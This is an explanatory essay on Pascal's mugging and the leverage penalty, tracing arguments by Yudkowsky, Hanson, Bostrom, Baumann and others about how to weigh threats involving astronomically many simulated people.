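# Leverage penalties against threats to harm vast numbers of simulated people

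## The mugger's threat and why ordinary caution does not answer it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. A stranger makes an almost certainly false claim about a payoff or harm so vast that even a tiny chance that the claim is true seems to outweigh everything else. The leverage penalty is one proposed answer. It makes your probability of being able to affect N people, before you look at any evidence, inversely proportional to N, so a claim about twice as many people starts out half as credible.

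The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the first version of the problem on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007, under the title *Pascal’s Mugging*. A man demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He claims to be a Matrix lord, someone outside our world who runs it and many others as computer simulations. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation, and the number is far larger than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe. The case assumes that simulated people matter as much as anyone else.

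Almost everyone would keep the five dollars, but it is hard to say what is wrong with paying. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at almost any odds. The mugging involves no infinities, so objections to infinite values do not apply to it.

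### The arithmetic of the threat

The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the rule with a bet on a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1. Declining is worth nothing, so playing is the better choice under this rule.

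Let N be the number of people the mugger threatens, and let p be how much more probable their deaths are if you refuse than if you pay. Refusing then causes p × N more deaths in expectation. Suppose that five dollars spent on something useful would save a thousandth of a life. To minimize expected deaths, you should pay whenever p × N is greater than one thousandth, which means whenever p is greater than 1/(1000N). When N is 3↑↑↑↑3, that threshold is absurdly low.

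Yudkowsky's 2013 retelling, *Pascal's Muggle*, turns the threat into an offer. A poorly dressed stranger in the street offers to use his powers to save a vast number of simulated people from dying, and to give them long and happy lives, if you give him five dollars. The arithmetic is the same as before, because comparing expected values depends only on the difference between your options. In both versions, N people die if you refuse and none die if you pay, so the threshold that p has to exceed is also the same.

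### Bits of evidence and the complexity penalty

Whether p meets the threshold depends on how you arrive at it. A prior is the probability you give a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

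It is convenient to count in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. A hypothesis with 20 bits against it has a prior of 2^−20, or one in 1,048,576. To bring it to about even odds you need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1. That sounds forbidding, but Yudkowsky points out that anyone with a coin can get hold of such evidence. Flip the coin twenty times and write down the sequence. Beforehand, the probability of that exact sequence was less than one in a million. Now you believe in it, and you are right to, because what you saw is more than a million times likelier if the coin fell that way than if it fell some other way. A tiny prior is therefore no obstacle in itself, provided that the evidence is there. (The mugger's bare word is weak evidence, since liars would say the same thing.)

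The standard way to set the prior is with a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. We find the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis and halve the hypothesis's prior for every bit of the program's length. This reduction is called the complexity penalty. The program's length is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, and prediction with such priors is called Solomonoff induction.

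A claim that sounds simple can require a long program. "Thor did it" explains lightning in fewer English words than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulated Thor would have to contain a complete mind, so it would be much longer than a program for the equations. Likewise, a program for "I am a Matrix lord" would have to specify the physical laws of a higher universe, the state of mind that led its inhabitant to make this offer, and some channel by which he reaches into our world to talk to you. Each bit needed to specify these details halves the claim's probability.

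This answer is reasonable when the mugger names a moderately large number. Suppose he offers to save 10^100 lives (a googol). Since 2^332 is roughly 10^100, a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to specify has a prior of about 10^−100, and the expected saving is about one life. A realistic specification would be much longer. Even a thousand bits is only 125 characters of plain text, barely enough for a sentence, let alone the physics of another universe. At a thousand bits, the prior is about 10^−301 and the expected saving is about 10^−201 lives, which is too little to justify paying him.

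### Numbers that outrun the penalty

The mugger next asks for the same five dollars in exchange for a googolplex of lives. A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. For the hypothesis to be improbable enough to offset that payoff, it would have to be more than a googol bits long, and *Pascal's Muggle* notes that this is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can seriously claim that the mugger's story is that complicated. In Python, a googol can be written in seven characters and a googolplex in eleven. Raising the offer from a googol lives to a googolplex therefore adds about 32 bits to the hypothesis, which makes it about four billion times less probable, while the payoff grows from a number with a hundred zeros to one with a googol zeros.

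Allowing a longer description for the rest of the story does not help. If the Matrix lord and his universe take a million bits to describe, the prior probability is about 10^−301,030. Multiplying that by a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100), gives about 10^(10^100 − 301,030), so the low prior reduces the exponent by only a negligible fraction.

A googolplex is small compared with the number in the original threat, 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky wrote it in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A double arrow is repeated exponentiation, worked from the right, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑4 is 3 raised to the power of 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. The mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 repeats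 the triple arrow. You start from 3, build a tower with that many threes, build another whose height is the result, and continue for 3↑↑↑3 stages.

A program of a few lines can define all of these. The complexity penalty depends only on the program's length, not on its running time or memory use, so the penalty for mentioning 3↑↑↑↑3 is small. The table gives rough figures for some smaller numbers, counting eight bits per character.

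| Lives at stake | Bits of improbability needed to offset them | Bits needed to write the number in Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 (a quintillion) | 60 | 48 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 | 56 |
| 3↑↑4 | 12 trillion | 80 |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | 3.3 × 10^100 | 88 |

An obvious fix is to also penalize hypotheses for the running time and memory they require. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a hack that solves the problem but shows no sign of being true. An agent with such a prior should also conclude that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating a backdrop takes much less computation than simulating galaxies.

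The problem also arises without a mugger. One early commenter observed that you can mug yourself by imagining that some act of yours, which nobody has asked for, decides whether 3↑↑↑↑3 people live or die. An agent that chose strictly by complexity-weighted expected value would already be considering such scenarios before anyone threatened it. For each scenario there is a less probable one with far more at stake, so the sum of expected utilities does not converge. Yudkowsky was worried about artificial intelligence, because a person can dismiss the threat as absurd, but a program built to follow this arithmetic would have no separate sense of absurdity to overrule it.

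### "He is lying", and other first replies

The mugger is very probably lying, but the expected loss already takes that into account, so you would have to be sure enough to make it small. Being 99.9% sure only divides N, the number of people he threatens to harm, by a thousand. Another commenter suggested giving his threat a probability of one over the square root of N. The expected loss is then the square root of N, which for 3↑↑↑3 people is still too large a number for anyone to write out.

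Better grounds for disbelief run into the same problem. A commenter in the 2007 thread proposed that 3↑↑↑↑3 people could not fit into any region of space that a person could ever affect, so the probability of the threat is exactly zero. That follows if the physics we observe is the physics of the outermost world, but the mugger denies this, and the commenter granted that the assumption was shaky. A being with such powers would also seem to have little use for five dollars. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) puts this in terms of likelihoods. A person without superpowers is much more likely than a person with them to try to extract your wallet with a story like this, so the attempt is evidence against the story. This seems right, but if a Matrix lord were a million times less likely than a con man to behave this way, the hypothesis would lose only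 20 bits, and the mugger's threat is large enough to outweigh a loss of a googol bits.

Another reply is that paying could have the opposite effect. The mugger might kill the people *because* you paid, or spare them because you refused. If that is exactly as probable as what he says, then p is zero and the size of N no longer matters. Tom McCabe, one of the first to respond to *Pascal's Mugging*, compared the threat to the possibility that typing QWERTYUIOP causes endless suffering in the world that runs our simulation. Typing it might also prevent just as much suffering, and nobody changes how they type. People often answer Pascal's Wager similarly, by arguing that for every possible god who rewards belief, there is another who rewards only atheists.

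Yudkowsky answers that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly, and there is no reason to expect them to. With infinite stakes, it is easy to argue that one infinity is as good as another, but finite stakes leave a remainder. Suppose the probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths if you refuse and the probability if you pay agree to the first googol decimal places and then differ. That difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, is still 3↑↑↑↑3 for all practical purposes. "He kills them if you refuse" and "he kills them if you pay" are different hypotheses, with different programs, and an agent that calculates their probabilities has no reason to want them to be equal.

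There is also some reason to think the probabilities are unequal. People do what they say they will do more often than chance would predict, so the mugger's statement is at least slight evidence that he will cause the harm if he is refused, rather than if he is paid. One commenter illustrated this by supposing that the same man had mugged you before, over smaller matters, and had kept his word every time. If paying instead slightly raises the risk, the agent is no better off. It would keep the five dollars even if a child in front of it needed them for medicine, because its decisions would still depend entirely on a tiny difference in probability between two far-fetched outcomes.

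Hiller and Hasan have since given the cancellation reply its most careful defence. They argue that the mugger's trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. For every fantastic reward that might follow from giving up the wallet, an equally large and equally probable one might follow from keeping it. A second stranger, for example, could reward you for having refused. Once you notice that the possibilities on the two sides match, you may disregard both. Small probabilities still count when they are not matched in this way. The slight chance that a car journey worsens the climate matters because the chance that it improves the climate is smaller.

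This argument is persuasive for a human being in an alley. None of us has probabilities precise enough to say which set of fantasies has the greater expected value, and declining to favour either seems reasonable. But the character who speaks for the defence also concedes that if the two sets were not equal in expected value, Pascal should perhaps take the offer. The defence therefore depends on an exact balance, which Hiller and Hasan derive from our having no reason to think otherwise. An agent whose prior comes from program lengths does have a reason, however slight, and with numbers this large a slight reason is enough to upset the balance.

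Several people in the thread objected instead that anyone who pays will soon attract more muggers. This is sound as practical advice, and it probably explains some of the instinct to refuse. But including those future losses in the expected-value calculation doesn't change the result, because a lifetime of lost five-dollar bills is negligible compared with p × N.

### Bostrom's wallet

The problem reached academic philosophy through the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he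 thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep a promise of 20,000 livres than a promise of 100, and he doubts that the man has such a sum.

The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can provide any finite quantity of it. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18, so Pascal can expect 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, treats two happy days as twice as good as one, and does not discount the future. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

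Yudkowsky thinks 10^18 is far too small to show the problem. He would put the probability that a random person is a Matrix lord below one in 10^18, which makes the deal a bad one. Sixty bits of complexity lower a hypothesis's prior probability enough to offset a payoff of a quintillion. The payoff has to come from at least two exponentiations, as a googolplex does, to exceed an exponential penalty. On this view, numbers up to 10^80, the number of atoms within range of our telescopes, should not be a problem for a sensible agent.

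The complaint is fair about the figure but less fair about the dialogue, since the mugger can promise any finite amount and could have named a larger one. Bostrom's Pascal goes wrong by committing to a probability before he hears the offer. When the mugger was promising livres, Pascal rightly thought larger payments less likely, but he stopped reasoning this way when the mugger offered magic. According to Branwen's notes, the philosopher Peter Baumann replied in the same issue that it is extremely implausible for the probability of delivery to be independent of the size of the promise.

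One of the 2007 commenters suggested to Yudkowsky that anyone who can imagine a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 can also imagine a probability of one over 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that we have to calculate a probability rather than choose it, and that the standard calculation gives nothing nearly that small. He added that we also cannot lower an outcome's probability merely because it would be terrible. He gave the example of the physicists who had to work out whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable, since the number of people an event would kill does not affect the physics. If the probability is to fall as the number of people threatened rises, the reason has to be something other than how bad the outcome would be.

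## 2007: Robin Hanson's suggestion and the argument for dividing by N

On 21 October 2007, two days after Yudkowsky posted his puzzle, the economist Robin Hanson left a two-sentence comment under it. Several people in the thread had proposed a low prior for any state of the world in which many people come to harm. Hanson proposed assuming instead that such states are only weakly correlated with what "any random person claims to be able to effect". He gave no argument or formula for this.

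The random person in Hanson's sentence is the mugger. Hanson asks you to doubt that a stranger's boast tells you anything about whether vast numbers of people are suffering somewhere, rather than to doubt that such suffering exists. This avoids treating an outcome as improbable because it would be terrible, but taken literally the sentence is too weak to defeat the mugger's argument. Even if his words raise the probability of the deaths by only one in a trillion, he can compensate by threatening far more than a trillion people. To prevent this, the correlation between his claim and the deaths would have to keep falling as the number of victims rose, and Hanson did not say whether it does, or how fast.

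Michael Vassar, another participant, called this a great point and "fairly trivially provable", but did not give the proof. He also changed Hanson's wording from many people being hurt to many people existing, and from what a person *claims* to be able to do to what a person *can* do.

Yudkowsky replied in *Pascal's Mugging* that he had missed the point until Vassar repeated it. He had thought Hanson was proposing an arbitrary penalty on outcomes where many people get hurt. He then saw a reason for such a penalty. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, "they can't all have sole control over each other's existence", so the probability that any one person's yes-or-no decision controls all the others has to shrink in proportion to the number of people.

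The proportional penalty is therefore Yudkowsky's, although he credited Hanson with the idea when he named it the leverage penalty in 2013. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not misunderstood him, but that he didn't think he had thought much about the suggestion at the time. In 2007 Yudkowsky called the argument a starting point rather than a full formal answer and asked for objections.

### Roots, leaves and a prior of c/N

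Yudkowsky's reply pictured the mugger's world as a tree. The person whose decision counts is at the root, and the people whose lives depend on that decision are the leaves. If there are N leaves and one root, a person picked at random has a chance of one in N + 1 of being at the root. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. If the mugger's story is true, there are N people whose lives depend on your decision.
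2. Among any N people, no more than some small number c can be solely responsible for what happens to the rest.
3. Before you consider any evidence about who you are, you should reason as if you might have been any of the people who exist.
4. Your prior probability of being solely responsible for N people is therefore at most about c/N.

The claim that N people exist (step 1) is open to doubt in the 2007 threat, because the victims don't exist yet, and if you pay they never will. One commenter objected that only the population of Earth and one Matrix lord exist, not 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky's wording partly covers this, because he was considering any situation in which somebody "has and uses" such a power. If some people in your position refuse and their muggers carry out the threat, the victims come into existence and vastly outnumber the people at the roots. But if everyone in your position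 paid, there would be no victims, and step 1 would be false. The 2013 version avoids this problem because the N people already live in the Matrix lord's simulations, and the only question is whether he saves them.

Step 2, the limit on how many people can be responsible, is the part Vassar could reasonably call provable. Two people can each control whether the other lives, as in a duel. But if there is a third person, the first two cannot both have sole control over whether she lives. This is true whatever the people are like and whatever physical laws they live under.

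Step 3 leaves the most room for disagreement. Counting shows only that a randomly chosen person is unlikely to hold this kind of power. To conclude that you probably don't hold it, you have to treat yourself as randomly chosen from some group. The two main theories of self-location, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, differ on which group that is.

The mugger can also try to exclude you from the count by promising that the people he creates will be unlike you and will know that they are powerless. You don't know that about yourself, so you can't be one of them. Yudkowsky anticipated this and answered that most minds in such situations would still be leaves. A commenter replied that if the victims all know that they are leaves, it is a tautology that you are at the root *if the mugger is telling the truth*. Solomonoff induction gives that possibility a probability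 greater than 1/2^(10^50), because describing the scenario takes far fewer than 10^50 bits. When that probability is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, the expected harm is again large enough that you would hand over the money.

The commenter was right about standard Solomonoff induction, which does not make the mugger's world N times less probable because N people depend on you. So the leverage penalty is an amendment to the standard prior. Anyone who defends it has to apply the count of roots and leaves before considering anything you know about yourself, including that you have just met a man in an alley. Yudkowsky does this in *Pascal's Muggle*, where the limit applies to priors assigned "at the dawn of reasoning", and all later reasoning about universes, their complexity and your experiences has to respect it. Nearly everyone in the mugger's world is a leaf and knows it, so your not being one is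 then strong evidence that you don't live in his world.

### Ten deciders and ten occasions

People are almost never solely responsible for anything. A patient's survival may depend on the surgeon, the ambulance driver and the friend who called for help. *Pascal's Muggle* therefore relaxes the definition of responsibility in two ways. First, you count as responsible for an event if the causal chain leading to it passes through no more than 10 people's decisions, including yours. Second, a person's fate, roughly how well their life turns out, can depend on more than one event. A fate must be important enough that about 10 decisions of similar size would settle the person's overall welfare to within 50 percent. Under these definitions, an agent picked at random from all the agents in reality has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fates of N people.

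This figure comes from counting links between deciders and the people who depend on them. Deciders settle each person's fate on at most 10 occasions, with at most 10 deciders on each, so each person has at most 100 links to deciders. A population of M people therefore has at most 100M links. Each decider responsible for N people accounts for at least N of those links, so there can be at most 100M/N such deciders, which is 100/N of the population.

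Suppose a world has a million people, and some of them are each responsible for the fates of a thousand. If every fate has one decider and one deciding occasion, the groups of a thousand cannot overlap, so there can be at most 1,000 deciders. That is one person in a thousand, or 1/N, where N is the number of people each decider is responsible for. If every fate has 10 deciders and 10 occasions, there can be up to 100,000, which is one person in ten, or 100/N.

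The result does not depend on the total population M, so the mugger gains nothing by adding that his universe contains many more people than he is threatening, or many other muggers with similar powers. For a group of 100 people or fewer, the limit is 100 percent or more, so it does not make ordinary responsibilities, such as a parent's or a bus driver's, any less probable.

*Pascal's Muggle* also applies the argument to nodes in a causal graph instead of people. A causal graph is a diagram in which each node represents an event or a thing, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The question becomes how many nodes can occupy a unique position with respect to N other nodes, rather than how many agents can be responsible for N people. "Unique" is again meant loosely, so up to 100 nodes can have that position with respect to any given node. By the same count of links, a randomly selected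 node has at most a 100/N chance of having that position with respect to N others. Because the count doesn't depend on minds or decisions, the argument might also extend to threats that involve no people.

Yudkowsky limits this claim to finite graphs, and the restriction is necessary. In an endless hierarchy, every node could control a million nodes on the level below it without any node having more than one controller, so the rule about sole control would hold everywhere. This couldn't happen in a finite hierarchy, because nearly all of the nodes would be on the bottom level, where they would control nothing. Yudkowsky replies that if problems arise only when we introduce infinity, perhaps the problem is with infinity. He may be right, but if reality is infinite, the argument needs another way to determine what share of the nodes have power over the rest.

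### Why a bigger number no longer helps the mugger

Let q be your credence that there is a world like the mugger's, in which somebody's decision settles the fates of N people. Your chance of being that person is at most c/N, and if you are, N lives depend on you. The expected number of lives at stake in your decision is then at most

q × (c/N) × N = qc.

N cancels out. The table shows the calculation for three threats, with q set at one in a million and c at 100. The last number, 3↑↑↑3, is the tower of more than seven trillion threes.

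| People threatened (N) | Expected lives at stake without the penalty (qN) | Probability that you hold the power (qc/N) | Expected lives at stake with the penalty (qc) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^6 | 1 | 10^−10 | 0.0001 |
| 10^30 | 10^24 | 10^−34 | 0.0001 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑3 ÷ 1,000,000 | 1 ÷ (10,000 × 3↑↑↑3) | 0.0001 |

The leverage penalty stops a mugger from making his threat more pressing by raising the number of people from a million to 3↑↑↑3. The penalty grows in proportion to the number itself, however compactly that number can be written, so the payoff can't outgrow it as it outgrew the complexity penalty.

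Whether to pay the mugger five dollars still depends on q and c, because the calculation leaves a fixed stake of up to qc lives. Suppose, as before, that five dollars spent on something useful would save a thousandth of a life, or $5,000 per life. The stake in the table, 0.0001 lives, is then worth 50 cents, so paying is worthwhile if he asks for a quarter but not if he asks for five dollars. If you think worlds like his are a hundred times more likely, so that q is one in 10,000, the stake rises to 0.01 lives, or $50, and paying five dollars is worthwhile.

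The choice of c makes just as much difference. If q is one in 10,000 but responsibility has to be undivided, so that c is 1, the stake falls back to 50 cents. If up to 20 people can share responsibility for an event, and 20 events can settle a fate, c is 400 and the stake is $200. The tens in Yudkowsky's version are round numbers that he picked to show that some such limit exists, and nothing in the argument says that they are the right ones. This hardly matters when the question is whether 3↑↑↑3 should dominate your decisions, because no plausible c is anywhere near that large. It matters a good deal if you want to know whether to pay. (The figures are also ceilings. The count shows how many people *could* hold such power, and the true number might be far lower.)

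In one of the dialogues in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, a man assigns a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to a mugger's offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The mugger points out that this still leaves an average of one life saved for $5, and asks whether that isn't a pretty good bargain. The man's only objection is that it compares poorly with charities that work to prevent human extinction. It would be a thousand times better than the alternative use of the money assumed above, which saves one life per $5,000.

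### Someone may hold the power, but probably not you

A simpler way to stop the stake from growing is to disbelieve in very large numbers of people. A commenter in the 2007 thread suggested that, given what we know about how humans originate and reproduce, the probability that 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist at all is roughly one over 3↑↑↑↑3. If that were right, it would neutralize the threat just as well. But it is a claim about the size of the world, and the argument about sole control doesn't support it. Solomonoff induction counts against it, because a short program can generate an enormous universe.

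The leverage penalty does not limit q. Even if you were certain that 10^30 people exist and that one of them is about to decide what happens to all the others, your prior probability of being that person would still be about one in 10^30. Similarly, suppose you hear that a billionaire is going to leave everything to one person, drawn at random from the eight billion alive. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the story is true, your chance of inheriting is one in 80 billion, almost entirely because so many people are in the draw.

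People in the thread confused these two kinds of doubt. One commenter had argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so the evidence you should demand from the mugger grows with the number he names. This commenter thought the argument about sole control was much the same, namely that it would be implausible to meet a man with that much power. Another commenter corrected him, "It's implausible that you're the person with that power." Everyone in a world could meet the same absurdly powerful being, who might visit them one after another, but they could not all be that powerful themselves, because several people would then control the same thing.

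Paying the mugger five dollars can make a difference only if his decision depends on yours, and in that case you, the victim, also have power over the fate of N people. If you knew that he really was a Matrix lord but would do as he pleased whether or not you paid, you would keep your money. The argument has changed since Hanson's comment, in which the random person was the one making the threat.

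*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, reaches the same result by counting encounters. A universe with room for 3↑↑↑↑3 people probably also contains astronomical numbers of people who face lying muggers, or who are dreaming, hallucinating or being pranked. If the number of false encounters grows in proportion to N, the chance that yours is genuine is about k/N for some constant k. If one person in a billion meets a false Matrix lord, then among 10^30 people there would be 10^21 false encounters for each genuine one, which makes k a billion. This is much larger than c because it accounts for your having had such an encounter, which most people never do. But k, like c, stays the same when the mugger raises his number.

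This way of counting is more intuitive because it explains what is probably happening when a stranger makes you the offer, but it also assumes more. The mugger could specify that none of the people he creates will ever think they are being mugged. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that there should still be many more people elsewhere in the multiverse, in various other circumstances, who face false muggers. That seems likely enough, but it is a guess about what very large worlds contain. The limit of 100/N doesn't depend on this guess, because it includes everybody, whatever they are experiencing.

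Thinking about encounters helps explain why a bystander should doubt the mugger about as much as you do. Suppose a woman across the alley overhears the whole conversation. Nobody's fate depends on her, so if the penalty applied only to you, she could believe the mugger while you had to dismiss him. That would be absurd, since you both have the same evidence. But false offers have bystanders too. If there are 10^21 false offers for every genuine one, and about as many people on average overhear a false offer as a genuine one, then nearly everyone who overhears such an offer is listening to a fraud.

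## 2007 to 2012: Threats that avoid the head count, and how steep the penalty should be

The limit of c/N comes from comparing the people who might have been making your decision with the people whose lives depend on it, and Yudkowsky treats them as one group. Shortly after he presented his argument, a commenter in the *Pascal's Mugging* thread described a threat in which the two groups differ. The mugger could threaten to create a factory farm outside our world with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs in it, instead of threatening to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 humans. The fifth arrow makes the number so much larger that the threat would be worse even if a pig mattered a googolplex times less than a person.

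Pigs never have to decide whether to pay a mugger, so perhaps you could not have been a pig. In that case, pigs drop out of the count, and it is no great coincidence that you are the one with the power. The example is therefore an objection to the third step of the argument, that you should reason as if you might have been anyone who exists. Another commenter wrote that the answer fails "unless your ethics and anthropics use the same measure". The ethical measure is how much each being matters, and the anthropic measure is how likely you were to be that being. In the head count, every person scores one on both, but a pig could matter a good deal even if you could never have been one.

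### One victim, or victims that cannot decide

The mugger can also threaten vast harm without a large population. One participant, who found the argument compelling for ordinary people, imagined a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. Others imagined one person with 3↑↑↑3 times the usual capacity for happiness, or one person in 3↑↑↑3 units of pain. The argument's first step, that N people depend on your decision, fails in these cases because only one person does. If the world contains just you and the victim, you had an even chance of being the one who decides, so finding that you are the decider is only one bit of evidence against the story.

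A later critic invented "glargs", which matter morally but cannot make decisions, and argued that Hanson's solution relies on the coincidence that the things we care about can also make decisions. Like the pig example, this objection targets the third step. The extreme case is an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. If the mugger offers it 3↑↑↑3 paperclips, the AI can be sure that no paperclip could have been in its place, so the number of paperclips gives it no reason to doubt him.

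Some participants wanted to restate the threat as 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, meaning whatever the target regards as bad, without specifying what the mugger would do. Another commenter objected that nobody can judge this claim without knowing what a unit is, since something the mugger thinks is bad might seem good to his target. The objection to the wording is fair, but threats involving pigs or pain are specific enough to avoid it.

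### Widening the count

The obvious way to handle threats involving pigs is to count observers, meaning anything that has experiences. You might then have been a pig, so the full penalty applies again. But counting observers creates a problem even without a mugger. Insects far outnumber people, so if insects have experiences, it is already surprising that you are a person. Counting observers also doesn't help with threats involving a single victim, or glargs and paperclips that experience nothing.

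Counting moments of experience instead of observers makes the penalty apply to some threats against a single victim. A person tortured for 3↑↑↑3 years has at least that many moments of pain, so if you might be living through any moment that anyone experiences, you should expect to be living through one of those and not a conversation with the mugger. Something similar may hold for the giant mind, since the participant who proposed it suggested that you should expect, with overwhelming probability, to be a figment inside it. That works if the mind's importance comes from the vast number of experiences it contains. But the mugger could instead threaten a single moment of pain that is 3↑↑↑3 times worse than any other, which would count as only one moment. Weighting each moment by its intensity would restore the penalty, but it assumes that you are more likely to be whoever matters more, which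 the defender needed to show.

Counting nodes in a causal graph, as Yudkowsky later did in *Pascal's Muggle*, covers glargs and paperclips too, because each one is a node whether or not it has a mind. It also covers a giant mind made of enormously many parts. But if you literally might have been any node, it is surprising that you are a person and not an atom. This is evidence against every universe in which atoms vastly outnumber people, including the one we appear to live in, and for one where the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. A defender could apply the limit only to positions of power and ignore how many other things exist. The limit would then give the right answer, but the idea that you might have been any node would no longer explain why it is true.

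A commenter in the 2007 thread suggested a repair that doesn't require you to have been a pig. It limits how far the ethical and anthropic measures can come apart. Suppose the story with N pigs has probability w, and a matching story, in which the mugger's victims are N people, is at most B times less probable. Now pool the people in all the possible worlds, weighting each person by the probability of their world. The decider in the pig story has a weight of w. The victims in the matching story have a combined weight of at least wN/B. Your chance of being the decider in the pig story is therefore at most about

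w ÷ (wN/B) = B/N,

and the expected number of pigs at stake is at most N × B/N, or B. The mugger gains nothing by adding pigs.

B might still be large. If it takes 30 more bits to describe a world full of people than a world full of pigs, B is about a billion, but if it takes a million more bits, B is about 10^301,030. The lower figure seems more plausible, since any world with a decider in it already contains one mind that a program could copy. The pooling is a bigger difficulty, because if the pig story is true, the N people in the matching story don't exist, and it is not obvious that you should reason as if you might have been one of them.

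The table shows how each repair fares. "Works" means that the penalty still grows in proportion to N.

| Threat | Count observers | Count moments of experience | Count causal nodes | Limit the gap to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vast numbers of pigs | Works | Works | Works | At most B at stake |
| One giant mind | Fails | Works if it has enough experiences | Works if it has enough parts | At most B at stake |
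| One person in pain for a vast time | Fails | Works | Works | At most B at stake |
| One moment of vast pain | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless worse pain needs more parts | At most B at stake |
| Glargs or paperclips without experiences | Fails | Fails | Works | At most B at stake |

Only the limit on the gap works in every case, because for any story with N units of something valuable, there is a story of similar complexity with N people in it. This fix also depends more than the others on a disputed view of who you might have been.

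Wei Dai, another participant, proposed a more drastic way to keep ethics and anthropics together, using one measure for both. He would weight each person by the complexity of the shortest description that picks them out, including the description of their universe. The weights of all the people in a universe then add up to no more than its prior probability, however many of them there are. Yudkowsky asked whether he could make his life more valuable by putting a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him, which would make him easier to describe. Wei Dai answered that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near him by almost the same factor, so it might make less difference than Yudkowsky expected. The proposal handles pigs as well as people, but it changes both what you value and what you believe. It also limits only the victims' total weight, so a threat to put a single victim in unlimited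 pain is still a problem.

### A larger promise from the same magic

Philosophers found another way to make the probability shrink, without considering who you might have been. Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009) replied to Bostrom's dialogue with two games. In the Very Simple Game, you name a number, then I name a number, and I win if mine is higher. Few people would agree to go first. In Still The Very Simple Game, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because I win only when m is greater than n. Bostrom's Pascal goes first when he commits to a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger wins by naming a larger number of happy days. Baumann proposes making the probability depend on the size of the promise.

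*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a blog post from October 2010, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal has a reason to doubt a promise of 20,000 livres because the man may not have that much money, but magic doesn't run out the way money does. Another critic compared a Matrix lord who can simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people with one who can simulate an incomparably larger number. The critic argued that the second is somewhat less probable, but that the drop in probability is far smaller than the increase in people, because most of the improbability lies in there being a Matrix lord at all.

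All of this is consistent with the anthropic argument, because a larger number lowers your chance of being the person whose decision counts without lowering the probability that a Matrix lord exists. This answers the objection when the victims are people. The objection still stands when they aren't people and none of the wider counts applies, or when the mugger runs many copies of you who all face him.

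Bostrom's mugger is one of the difficult cases, because he offers happiness to Pascal himself. Pascal is both the decider and the only beneficiary, so counting people gives no penalty, though counting moments does. If Pascal really had 10^18 happy days ahead of him, almost none of his life would take place before the first of them, and it would be very surprising to find himself still in the alley.

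Baumann's approach covers every kind of payoff, whether the mugger offers happy days or paperclips, but it gives no reason for the probability to fall quickly enough. The most natural reason is that a liar has more to gain from naming a huge number than an honest mugger does, but this can't account for a penalty of 1/N. The number 3↑↑4 takes about 80 bits to write down. If honest Matrix lords choose their numbers as the complexity penalty would suggest, about one in 2^80 of them names it. Even if every liar named it, hearing it would multiply the odds that the mugger is lying by no more than 2^80, while offsetting 3↑↑4 lives would take a factor of about 2^(12 trillion).

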